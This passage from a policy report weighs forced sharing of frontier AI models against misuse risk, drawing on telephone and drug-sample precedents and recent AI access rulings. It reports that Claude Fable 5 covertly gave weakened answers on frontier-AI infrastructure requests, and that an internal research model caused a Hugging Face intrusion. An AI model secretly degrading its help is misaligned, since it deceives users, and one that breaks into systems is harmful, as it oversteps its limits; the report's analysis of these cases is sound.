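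Neither Greenblatt nor Commey counts rivals. Greenblatt barely considers competition, and Commey combines it with privacy and local control in a general benefit term. The published work is therefore more useful for estimating the added misuse risk than the gain in contestability.

### Tiered access

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes sorting models into tiers instead of calculating a total. Developers would open a model only as far as they could demonstrate that it was safe. Most models could remain freely available. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access. Other researchers could use the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that doesn't give them its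 weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers. The first contains limited models for teaching, which anyone may download. The second contains stronger models for research and business, with identity checks that become stricter as the models improve. The third contains frontier models, which only vetted organizations may use, with no public downloads. Each model is assessed on four criteria: capability, autonomy, the seriousness of its field, and its intended use and safety record. It goes into the highest tier indicated by any one of them. A model with modest knowledge of biology would still go into the top tier if it could act alone for long periods.

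Tiers are easier to administer than a ratio, and they spare harmless models the rules meant for dangerous ones. But a duty to share would apply to the leader's best model, which would almost always belong in the top tier. Rivals would then get structured access, the remedy that helps them least. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They hope that a broad middle tier and access for vetted researchers will limit this, but neither would give a rival its own frontier model.

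A tiered law could do more for competition by adding compute sharing in the top tier. Rivals could then train their own model under the same security and testing rules, without getting the leader's weights.

### What a delay can buy

A government could also require the leader to share its model, but only after a delay. Defenders would get the model first and use it to protect themselves before attackers obtained it. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical defender succeeds:

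P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which capable attackers obtain an equivalent model by other means, and τ is the length of the delay in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average and attackers take just over a year. A three-month delay gives a defender a 42% chance of being protected in time. Six months gives 60% and a year gives 70%, but even an endless delay gives only 72%, because some attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere before the defender is ready.

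If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year delay works only 11% of the time, and extending it would hardly help. The slow repairs during Project Glasswing suggest that the government would do better to speed up the defenders.

Delay also hurts rivals. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months, so a rival that received each model six months late would always be at least one version behind. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to this outcome, warning that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism". The objection is strongest against a delay with no fixed end. Commey suggests tying early access to specific results, such as tested patches and protected systems. A regulator could add a final date so that the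 leader had no reason to stall.

### Which combination suits each hazard

Delay works best in cybersecurity, because defenders can fix many flaws within months. The government could sensibly give vetted defenders the full model first, open the API to everyone later, and consider releasing the weights only when models of similar strength were already available. Some defenders also need a copy they can run themselves. When an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models. According to Commey, those models refused because the material contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines. A government could arrange for emergency responders to hold a suitable model in advance without publishing it.

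A delay of a few months is too short to protect widely used cryptographic methods. It makes more sense to withhold particular findings until replacements for the affected methods are ready, and to filter related requests on the leading developer's servers. This filtering requires that the weights not be published.

A short delay does little to reduce biological risk, because vaccines and other defenses take longer to prepare. A combination of controls looks more promising. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if frontier models stayed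 closed with strong safeguards and the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The experts' opinions concern events with almost no precedent. Still, they support sharing the model through an API with biology filters, alongside a screening law. They count against publishing the weights, because the protections the experts were asked to assume include keeping the weights closed. If a government did order publication, Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

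Delaying the sharing of **autonomous models** gives testers more time to find dangerous behavior, but the danger also depends on who runs the model and how closely they watch it. It can arise before a model is shared. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigation found one of its own internal research models was the main cause of the Hugging Face intrusion. If a model were shared through an API or in monitored data centers, someone could at least stop it if it misbehaved.

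Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes building such controls into the chips. A chip could prove what software it was running, and the system could limit the computing power available to anything unverified. Open weights could then spread widely under some supervision. Gomes argues that restricting access alone may push people towards foreign providers and hidden uses that are harder to supervise. But existing chips will stay in service for years, so published weights could run on them unsupervised long after the new chips arrive.

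In AI research, the help that lets a rival catch up is also the hazard, so delaying it protects the leader's advantage for as long as the delay lasts. The most direct way to combine remedies is to give a few rivals both compute and structured access with the research filters lifted. If the effects in the invented example simply add together, this produces 2.5 rivals and 3.4 units of risk, which is a better ratio than compute sharing alone and within a limit of 5. In practice the risk would probably be higher than the sum, because a better research assistant would let each rival do more with its chips.

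### Whether fast followers make compulsion unnecessary

All this assumes that rivals need the government's help. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), a *Minnesota Law Review* essay, argues that they don't. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. Other scholars had suggested that AI might be one, because training a model is expensive but answering each request is cheap.

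Goldstein and Salib reply that a follower can train a nearly equal model about six months later for a fraction of the price. They argue that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. They add that performance improves slowly as developers add computing power, so a rival that spends much less is only somewhat behind. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4.

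They also doubt that a large customer base gives the leader a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer can check, which requires well-designed problems more than records of users' conversations. Some temporary market power may even be useful, since it rewards companies for expensive research. They suggest that if AI did become a natural monopoly, the best remedy might be "nothing, at least for now".

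The measured lag of open models, usually well under a year, supports this view. But the cost argument is weaker than it looks. If costs halve every eight months, a follower that waits six months still pays about 60% of what the leader paid. The rest of the saving must come from accepting a slightly weaker model, learning from published methods, or distilling the leader's answers. V3 also appeared 21 months after GPT-4, and its $5 million cost excludes earlier research. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now copy V3's methods.

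Their objection changes the numbers in the ratio. If six of the eight rivals would have caught up within a year anyway, publishing the weights adds only two rivals. Some of the risk would also have arrived anyway, but publication would bring it forward.

The main reply is that AI which speeds up AI research can make a lead reinforce itself, a possibility that Goldstein and Salib do not discuss. A formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows how this bears on followers. The gap between a leader and a follower changes at the rate

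ν − a − δG

where ν is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the size of the gap, and δ is the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches the follower. A bigger gap leaves more to copy, so if the speeds stay constant the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ.

Suppose that each year the leader does work that would have taken two years at the old pace, the follower does one year's worth, and δ is 1 per year. The gap settles at one year's worth of work, which is the world Goldstein and Salib describe. If AI then doubles the leader's speed again but not the follower's, the gap grows towards three years' worth. Forced sharing could reduce the gap by raising δ, and doubling δ would halve it to one and a half years' worth. Sharing compute would also reduce it by raising a. But if the leader kept accelerating, a fixed amount of sharing would not stop the gap from growing.

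RAND, an American research organization, calls the extreme case a "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead becomes close to permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on the same idea, reports 4,000 simulated futures. Of those that ended in permanent dominance, 96% involved self-reinforcing progress at the frontier. Dominance by this route took a median of about ten years, though some runs took only three. These results follow from the essay's assumptions and don't establish how likely those assumptions are.

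Parker Whitfill counters in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* that self-improvement could help a follower as much as the leader. If the leader uses each model to train the next and then sells the latest one, a follower can buy it and use it to train the model after that, without having paid for the earlier steps. The argument fails if the leader keeps its best model to itself or can stop customers from using it for AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds no expert consensus on whether automated research will make progress accelerate or level off, and warns that new data may not settle the question.

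The fast-follower objection is therefore strong for models that companies sell but much weaker for models they keep internal. A government that relied on this objection would need to know how far each developer's internal models were ahead of its public ones. Public benchmarks can't measure that gap, so developers would have to report it or let an outside body measure it.

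## How safety rules protected incumbents in telephones and medicines

A duty to share frontier AI would probably exempt cases where sharing is too dangerous, which would give incumbents a reason to exaggerate the danger. Leading American telephone and drug companies were once in a similar position, and some used the real hazards in their industries to keep competitors out.

### Telephones

Telephones in different homes share wires and switching equipment, so a badly designed device in one house can put a dangerous voltage on a line that a repair worker is handling, damage the telephone company's equipment, disrupt its billing machines or interfere with other people's calls.

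For much of the twentieth century, the Bell System, a group of companies led by AT&T, ran most American telephone service and rented customers their telephones. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with regulators, forbade customers to attach any "equipment, apparatus, circuit or device not furnished by the Telephone Company". Tran's *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* traces the rule to customers' contracts from 1899. Bell could disconnect anyone who broke the rule. Because it covered harmless devices as well as dangerous ones, Bell didn't have to show that a rival's product was harmful.

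One such product was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room couldn't overhear. Customers were using about 40,000 of them in early 1950, compared with more than 35 million Bell telephones. Bell told customers to remove the device or risk losing their service, and some distributors stopped selling it after Bell contacted them. In December 1948, Hush-A-Phone complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service. Popular accounts often say that AT&T sued to crush the company, but Tran shows that Hush-A-Phone brought the case.

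The FCC held hearings in January 1950 but didn't reach a final decision until December 1955, when it ruled for Bell. It found that the device did not physically impair Bell's facilities but made speech somewhat harder to understand, and it counted this as a harm to the public. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. The judges pointed out that a caller could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that this affected nobody outside the conversation. They held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

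The FCC then ordered Bell to allow any device that did not injure its employees, its facilities or the public's use of the service. Bell made the narrowest possible change to its tariff. It still banned every device with an electrical connection and allowed others only if someone proved them harmless.

The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, who invented the Carterfone to link a telephone line to a two-way radio. Carter's company sold 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, and Bell cut off customers it caught using one. Carter filed an antitrust suit, which the courts referred to the FCC. In June 1968 the FCC ruled that the Carterfone met a need and did not harm the network. It struck down the tariff but let the telephone companies propose a new one.

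AT&T's new tariff, filed in January 1969, let customers connect their own equipment only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a device that the telephone company supplied. It sat between the customer's equipment and the line to keep harmful signals out of the network. A customer who bought a modem from a rival still needed a Bell device to connect it. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of arrangement, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*, and 160,000 were in use by July 1978.

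State regulators had their own reason to support Bell, because its equipment profits helped keep local telephone rates low. Using AT&T data, they examined 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and concluded in April 1973 that such equipment had made service worse. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Faults in rivals' products are weak evidence against them unless they are compared with faults in the incumbent's products.

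But Bell's concern was sometimes justified. In 1974 Phonemate wanted to sell a battery-powered answering machine without Bell's protective device. The FCC assumed that the machine's four batteries could do no harm, but a design fault meant that it could in some circumstances. History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* recounts that AT&T agreed to supply protective circuitry for Phonemate to build into every machine. The episode suggested that manufacturers could include the protection in their own products.

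In October 1975, the FCC adopted a general rule that let manufacturers connect equipment directly to the network if it met the agency's technical standards. The standards and the procedures for registering equipment ran to 112 pages. AT&T had to certify its own products too. State regulators fought the system in court until the Supreme Court declined to hear their case in 1977.

The rules are still in force as Part 68 of the FCC's regulations, set out in eCFR's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*. They define harm narrowly, as electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to equipment, faulty billing, and worse service for people other than those on the call. Under that definition, the FCC's 1955 objection to the Hush-A-Phone would fail. An industry council now publishes the technical standards, and anyone who disputes them can appeal.

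A telephone company can still disconnect a harmful device immediately if there is no time to warn the customer. But the disconnection must be temporary, and the company must promptly notify the customer, give them a chance to fix the problem, and tell them they have the right to complain to the FCC.

There is no well-known estimate of the financial cost of Bell's restrictions, but they delayed competitors for years. Hush-A-Phone waited almost eight years for a court to rule in its favor, and almost 29 years passed between its complaint and the end of the litigation over registration. During that time, Bell could keep many competing products off its lines or make them more expensive to use.

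### Medicines

Thalidomide is the best-known example of a drug that needs strict controls. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that it caused deformities in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. *A Second Look at the CREATES Act*, a 2016 article that defends brand-name drug companies, cites this estimate. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, on condition that its maker, Celgene, tightly restricted who could prescribe, sell and receive it.

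Since 2007 the FDA has had explicit power to require a safety program, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) counted 72 active programs that January, of which 45 restricted how companies could distribute the drug or how patients could use it. Without these restrictions, the FDA would have had to keep some useful drugs off the market.

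The restrictions also gave brand companies power over their future competitors. A company that wants to sell a generic, a cheaper copy of a drug, usually has to test it against samples of the original, which it would normally buy from a wholesaler. But a wholesaler that sold a restricted drug to an unauthorized company might violate the safety program, so the generic company had to ask the brand company for samples, and no law required the brand company to sell them.

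Brand companies had a strong reason to refuse. Kades (2021) told a Senate subcommittee in *A Canary in the Coal Mine for the Failure of U.S. Competition* that a generic takes on average 90% of the market within a year of launch. Generic prices eventually fall to roughly 15% of the original price.

Some brand companies refused to supply samples or delayed for years. The generic manufacturer Amneal requested samples of a restricted drug in December 2013 and still didn't have them when it testified to the Senate in June 2016, four months after signing a supply agreement with the brand company. By March 2017 the FDA had received roughly 150 inquiries from generic companies about difficulty getting samples.

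The 2007 law prohibited brand companies from using safety restrictions to block or delay a generic. From 2014, the FDA offered to review a generic company's safety plans and tell the brand company in writing that selling samples would not violate the restrictions. But the FDA had no power to order the sale, so the brand company could still refuse.

A few companies restricted distribution when no regulator had asked them to. Turing Pharmaceuticals did this with pyrimethamine, a drug with a well-understood safety record, and raised its price by 5,000%. *Don't sell out safety* (Worthy, 2016) strongly defends the FDA's safety programs but concedes that Turing's restriction had no medical justification and served only to hold off competition.

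Congress responded in December 2019 with the CREATES Act (Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples). The Heritage Foundation's *How We Can Lower Drug Costs and Protect Free Markets at the Same Time* explains that supporters wanted a specific law because antitrust suits over samples were slow, expensive and unlikely to succeed, as courts generally don't require a company to help a competitor.

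For a drug with safety restrictions, the Act works as follows:

1. The generic company asks the FDA for authorization to obtain samples. If it plans tests on people, it must show that its protections are comparable to those in the existing safety program.
2. The FDA has 120 days to respond. According to Coleman, in *Overview*, a company whose plan falls short can apply again, which starts a new 120-day period.
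3. The generic company sends the authorization and a written request to a named officer of the brand company.
4. The brand company has 31 days to deliver enough samples for testing, at no more than the normal wholesale price and with no extra conditions.
5. If it doesn't, the generic company can sue in federal court. A court that rules for the generic company must order the sale and make the brand company pay its legal costs.

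The court must add a penalty if the brand company delayed without a legitimate business justification or disobeyed the order to sell. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires a penalty large enough to deter delay but caps it at the revenue the company earned from the drug after the deadline. If a drug brought in $600 million a year and its maker withheld samples for six months past the deadline, the penalty could reach $300 million. Before the Act, the company would have kept that money. The court can also order the sale before it settles the penalty, so a dispute over money need not delay the samples.

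The Act also deals with the brand companies' fear of lawsuits. A brand company is not liable if a generic company mishandles the samples. The brand company also has a defense if it had no product to sell, if the generic company could freely buy the drug from wholesalers, or if the generic company failed to accept a proper offer in time.

Cox (2024), in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, found only two disputes that had reached court by December 2024, and neither got past the opening stage. In one, a brand company sought a ruling that it owed the other company nothing. In the other, Teva sued Amicus Therapeutics in 2021 over samples of Galafold, a drug for a rare genetic disorder. FDAnews' *Teva Sues Amicus for Refusing to Share Galafold Supplies* reports Teva's complaint that the first two packs had come more than six months late and that Amicus had refused a follow-up request.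 Teva dropped the suit after Amicus agreed to supply what Teva wanted, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*.

The generic industry has said that refusals to supply samples have almost or entirely disappeared, and Kades testified that the Act had "effectively eliminated" two delaying tactics. Both accounts come from supporters of the Act, but Cox, a critic, accepts that it has succeeded in its main aim. Almost no public information exists on how many requests companies make or how long samples take to arrive. The FDA used to list products that had prompted complaints, but the FDA's *Access to Product Samples* explains that the agency took the list down because the Act directs complaints to the brand companies and the courts.

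The FDA's decisions provide better evidence about safety. The agency had issued 60 authorizations and denied only two, according to an undated Citeline report, *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. So generic companies that applied could nearly always satisfy the FDA that they would handle the drug safely. That doesn't prove every earlier refusal was a pretext, since companies with weak safety plans may not have applied.

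Getting samples removes only one obstacle to competition. Teva tested its copy of Galafold and applied to sell it, but then faced a patent suit. Under a settlement that Amicus Therapeutics (2024) announced, Teva generally can't launch its version until January 30, 2037.

The usual estimate of the cost of withholding samples is $5.4 billion a year. It comes from a 2014 study of 40 drugs that generic companies said they could not copy because of the restrictions. Matrix Global Advisors, a consulting firm, did the study, and the generic industry's trade association paid for it. Thompson (2014), in *Are drug companies using safety rules to block generic competition?*, reports that the federal government's share was $1.8 billion a year.

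The American Hospital Association news item *CREATES Act Advances in Senate* reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which has no stake in drug sales, estimated that the CREATES bill would save $3.8 billion over ten years. If that figure covers only federal spending, as the office's estimates usually do, it is about a fifth of what the industry's study would imply for the government over a decade. The two figures measure different things, because patents or slow testing would still block some savings even if the bill provided samples. But the gap is a good reason to treat $5.4 billion as a high estimate.

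### The brand companies' defense

Brand companies said they refused samples because a generic company might handle a dangerous drug carelessly, and if someone got hurt, the brand companies could be sued and their reputations damaged. An FDA letter might not have protected them in court. *A Second Look at the CREATES Act* points out that Celgene did provide thalidomide to generic companies that agreed to its safety conditions and documented their precautions. Mylan, a generic company, declined to provide some of the information Celgene wanted and sued instead.

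The article also argues that the problem was small. In 2016 only 42 programs restricted how drugs were used or distributed, and seven of those already covered generic versions. Companies had applied to sell generic copies of several other restricted drugs, so some had evidently obtained samples. But a few drugs can account for a lot of spending, and the number of successful applicants doesn't show how long they waited.

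Another part of the defense is unrelated to safety. The article cites a long-standing principle that manufacturers may choose their customers, and warns that a duty to sell samples is in effect a duty to manufacture for competitors. This is a serious argument against compulsory sharing in general, and it would apply equally to a harmless drug. A regulator that hears both arguments from the same company needs to judge them separately, because better safety precautions can address only the safety argument.

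Congress answered the safety objection with the FDA's authorization and the liability objection with legal protection for the seller. Cox thinks Congress went too far. Under the Act, the generic company decides how much of the drug it needs, and a brand company may have to supply a buyer or face a lawsuit before the buyer proves that it can legally handle medicines. The FDA's authorization reduces this last problem for restricted drugs, but companies that request other drugs don't need it. Cox also argues that a brand company acting in good faith could face severe penalties for missing a deadline.

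### What the two fixes have in common

Both reforms kept protections against the hazard. Telephone equipment still has to meet safety standards, and patients still get thalidomide only under strict controls. But the company that stood to lose sales no longer decides whether a rival is safe enough. The FCC wrote technical standards, and the FDA reviews safety plans.

Earlier reforms had gaps that let incumbents keep obstructing competitors. The 1956 court ruling gave customers a right but left Bell to write the new tariff, and Bell kept most of its ban. The Carterfone decision also left the tariff to Bell, which then required the protective device. In medicines, the 2007 law prohibited obstruction but didn't give the FDA power to order a sale. The FDA's letters from 2014 provided an outside judgment on safety, but a brand company lost nothing by ignoring them.

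The CREATES Act therefore added a deadline and a penalty based on what the drug maker gains from delay. The maker of a very profitable drug could have treated a fixed fine as a business expense. Part 68 has no comparable penalty, but it has less need for one. Once a device is approved, a customer can plug it in without asking the telephone company, so the company can't cause delay by failing to answer. AT&T also faced a government antitrust suit from 1974 and a growing number of private ones, which made obstruction more costly.

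A law on sharing AI could copy most of this. An independent body could set the safety test and apply it to the incumbent's own products as well as its rivals'. It could give the incumbent a short deadline to share or explain its refusal, and base the penalty for unjustified delay on the revenue the incumbent earned during the delay.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

A faulty telephone can injure a worker or disrupt a local exchange, but the telephone company can disconnect it. A misused drug sample can cause severe injury, but a generic company receives a limited number of doses and can't copy them instantly. A regulator that wrongly approved a modem could withdraw the approval after the first faults, whereas withdrawing approval for a release of model weights would achieve almost nothing, because nobody can recall the copies.

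The safety tests are also much harder to write for AI. An engineer can measure the voltage a device puts on a line, and the result will be much the same next year. The FDA can compare a generic company's precautions with a program it has already approved. There is no equally settled or lasting test of whether a model would help people make weapons. The FCC could also check Bell's warnings against records of actual faults, but a regulator trying to prevent rare catastrophes would not have such records.

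Timing is also a problem. The FDA's 120 days and the brand company's 31 add up to about five months. That is short for a drug that may stay profitable for ten years or more, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about three months. An AI regulator would have to decide faster than the FDA, with a less reliable test and more to lose from a mistake. A heavy penalty for delay might also push an incumbent to share a model it had good reason to withhold.

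The incumbents in these two cases also gave up less than a forced release would require. Bell let customers attach other companies' equipment but kept its network. Brand companies sold samples but kept their patents, and generic companies still had to develop and manufacture their own versions. API access is a closer parallel, because the incumbent keeps the model and can suspend a dangerous user. Part 68's rule for emergency disconnections would suit API access well, because it gives a disconnected user a chance to fix the problem and a right to complain.

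## Safety exemptions in AI access rules

No law yet requires a developer to share a frontier model, so nobody has had to write a safety exemption from such a requirement. But companies, regulators and judges already decide when danger justifies denying an AI company something it needs to compete. Four recent cases differ in who judges the danger, what test they use, how fast they decide, and where a rejected company can appeal.

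### Fable 5 and help with AI development

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier AI. If users asked for help with the infrastructure for training large AI models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without notifying them. Users could, however, see when its biology and cyber limits sent a request to a weaker model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

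Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems would pose similar risks to its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It was also concerned about the overall pace of AI development, though unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted filters that would also stop the companies most willing to break those terms. The filters target work such as building systems for a model's main training, spreading that training across many chips, and designing AI chips. Anthropic said they should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

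Researchers began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the hidden limits "appalling" and anti-science. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly.

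Anthropic ended the secrecy by the next day but kept the limits. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Anthropic's apps now pass affected requests to an older Opus model and tell the user. Companies that use the API get a refusal with a category explaining it, and can choose to have the older model answer instead.

The 0.03% estimate is a fair measure of how rarely ordinary customers would notice the limits, but the effect on competition could still be large because few companies build frontier models. If, for illustration, those companies sent 0.1% of all requests, and every limited request came from them, the filters would affect 30% of their requests.

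Secrecy had one advantage for safety, because a user who sees a refusal can keep rewording the request until the filter misses it. But it also kept rivals from complaining, since a company that received bad advice about its training system would probably have blamed the model or its own engineers. Outside researchers who tested Fable 5 on such work would also have published misleading results.

Even when the limits are visible, Anthropic judges the danger, writes the test and applies it in seconds, and no outside body can overrule it. The test also poorly fits Anthropic's stated reason, which was concern about developers with weaker safeguards. The filters respond to the subject of a request, so a rival that took more care than Anthropic would get the same refusal as a reckless one. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's own threshold for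 dangerously accelerating research.

Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, called the policy "the opposite of the safe path". He pointed out that Anthropic was letting the leading lab use the best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The frontier would therefore keep advancing, and power would become more unequal. His objection suggests the reverse rule, in which only the leader abstains from using its best model for AI research.

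That rule would certainly stop a lead from compounding. In the earlier example, a leader was six months ahead and its AI doubled its pace. If the leader abstained and the rival used the model, the rival would do two years' work in a year while the leader did one, and would end the year six months ahead. The rule would then have to apply to the new leader. The lead might alternate between companies, but the field as a whole would not slow down, so the rule would not address Anthropic's concern about pace. If everyone abstained, the gap would stay at six months and progress would be slower, which would address that concern much better.

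Either version would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see which model a company's staff are using. A company that abstained voluntarily might also lose its lead to a less careful one. But abstaining would also make its claim that the model is dangerous more believable than if it only denied the model to competitors.

### Android's restricted features

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act to order Google to open 11 features of its Android phone software to other companies' AI assistants. According to the AI services part of the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, and many of these features were available almost exclusively to Google's own assistant, Gemini.

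One of the 11 features is the use of small AI models that come installed on Android phones. Other companies' assistants must be able to call these models on equal terms with Google's own services. So European law already requires a company to share access to an AI model, although models that fit on a phone are far below the frontier.

Google may restrict five of the features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards:

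- **Screen automation:** operating other apps as a person would, for example to order a meal.
- **Structured on-device integration:** carrying out tasks that other apps make available, such as sending a message.
- **System integration:** changing the phone's settings.
- **Centralized data access:** reading data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share.
- **Context-aware intelligence:** making suggestions based on the screen, the user's location and similar information.

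An assistant that can read email and operate apps poses a real hazard, because a malicious message could trick it into sending private data to a stranger. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, points out that these features also have the greatest competitive value. Until a rival's assistant is certified, it can't match Gemini at understanding what the user is doing and acting on it.

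Google will write the certification terms, publishing a draft by February 1, 2027, and the final version by May 1. The terms must be objective and may not add commercial conditions. Applicants must get a decision within four weeks. The Commission says independent third parties will certify apps along with Google, but according to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves those certifiers, can revoke any certification, and appoints the body that hears appeals.

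Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. The decision doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. Some certification criteria are similarly loose, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Examiners acting in good faith could disagree about whether an assistant meets that standard, and Google has a reason to prefer the stricter judgment.

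The Commission was much stricter with Apple in March 2025, in a decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. The Digital Markets Act lets a platform take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system. The Commission held that this exemption did not cover security and privacy in general, and that a platform could not have discretion over which companies benefit. It added that a platform can't refuse outside companies because it distrusts them, since nobody can independently verify that distrust.

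Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission probably sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from physical accessories. The distinction is sensible because an assistant with control of a phone can do far more damage than a pair of headphones. It justifies screening assistants, but not having Google run the screening. The Commission could have kept the same conditions and itself chosen the certifiers and the appeal body.

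### The security check on search data

A companion decision, issued the same day, requires Google to share anonymized search data with other search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. The data covers what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Recipients may not use it to train general-purpose AI models.

Google had offered such data since March 2024, but with privacy protections that removed most of its value. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that this rule and a second one removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. The program attracted one licensee, which bought only a small sample.

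The new rules divide the checks among three parties. Google first reviews each applicant against fixed criteria. It can reject a company that is under EU sanctions, can't protect data sent outside Europe, or is neither established nor a credible newcomer. A newcomer must have raised more than €50 million, and every applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Google can also reject a company controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity risk. One sign of this risk is a law that requires companies to report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them.

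If an applicant passes but Google still thinks it threatens public security, Google must ask the European Commission for an exemption, and the Commission decides. The search-data part of the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* also requires an independent auditor to check each recipient's protections before the recipient gets any data, again within six months, and then every year.

These criteria are much easier to verify than Android's, and Google doesn't make the final decision on the most political question. But a promising startup with 10,000 users gets nothing under them.

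Google's privacy concern had some basis. In April it told a Politico newsletter that its security team had taken less than two hours to identify users by name from queries shared under the Commission's draft rules. Some of the queries revealed sensitive details such as pregnancy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also objected to the draft, arguing that a wider variety of recipients creates more points where data could leak. The Commission had the anonymization method tested, revised it, and now requires Google to hide each user in a group of at least 1,000.

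In June Google asked for 60 more days to develop privacy measures and 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the law gave it six months to finish and made no exceptions. The deadline kept Google from prolonging the process, but it also meant the Commission had to decide on a disputed privacy protection without the extra tests. The Commission will review the measures every two years, but these reviews can't recover data that has already leaked.

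Google challenged both decisions at the EU's General Court in late September. It argues that Android is already open and that the search-data rules lack adequate safeguards and user consent, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the search-data order in the meantime. No ruling on that request had been reported by early December. Without a suspension, sharing must begin in January 2027.

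### Qualified Competitors in the US search case

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, and issued a final judgment in December 2025. The judgment requires Google to share parts of its search index and user data with companies that count as "Qualified Competitors", and to supply them with search results and text ads.

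To qualify, a company has to meet data security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. It must also pose no risk to US national security, a condition much vaguer than the others. The plaintiffs (the Justice Department and a group of states), not Google, decide who qualifies.

A Technical Committee of five experts advises the plaintiffs, recommends the security standards, audits the competitors, and checks that the data Google provides works. In *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google*, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend that the committee treat any dispute lasting more than 30 days as a likely problem and take it to the court if Google is responsible for the delay. They also want competitors that complain to be protected from retaliation.

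One contributor to their report works for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that could benefit from the judgment, and the recommendations unsurprisingly favor competitors. But they rely on a good precedent, a similar committee that oversaw the remedies in the US antitrust case against Microsoft two decades ago. That committee had people on site, could interview employees and read source code, and turned the Microsoft judgment's broad language into measurable benchmarks.

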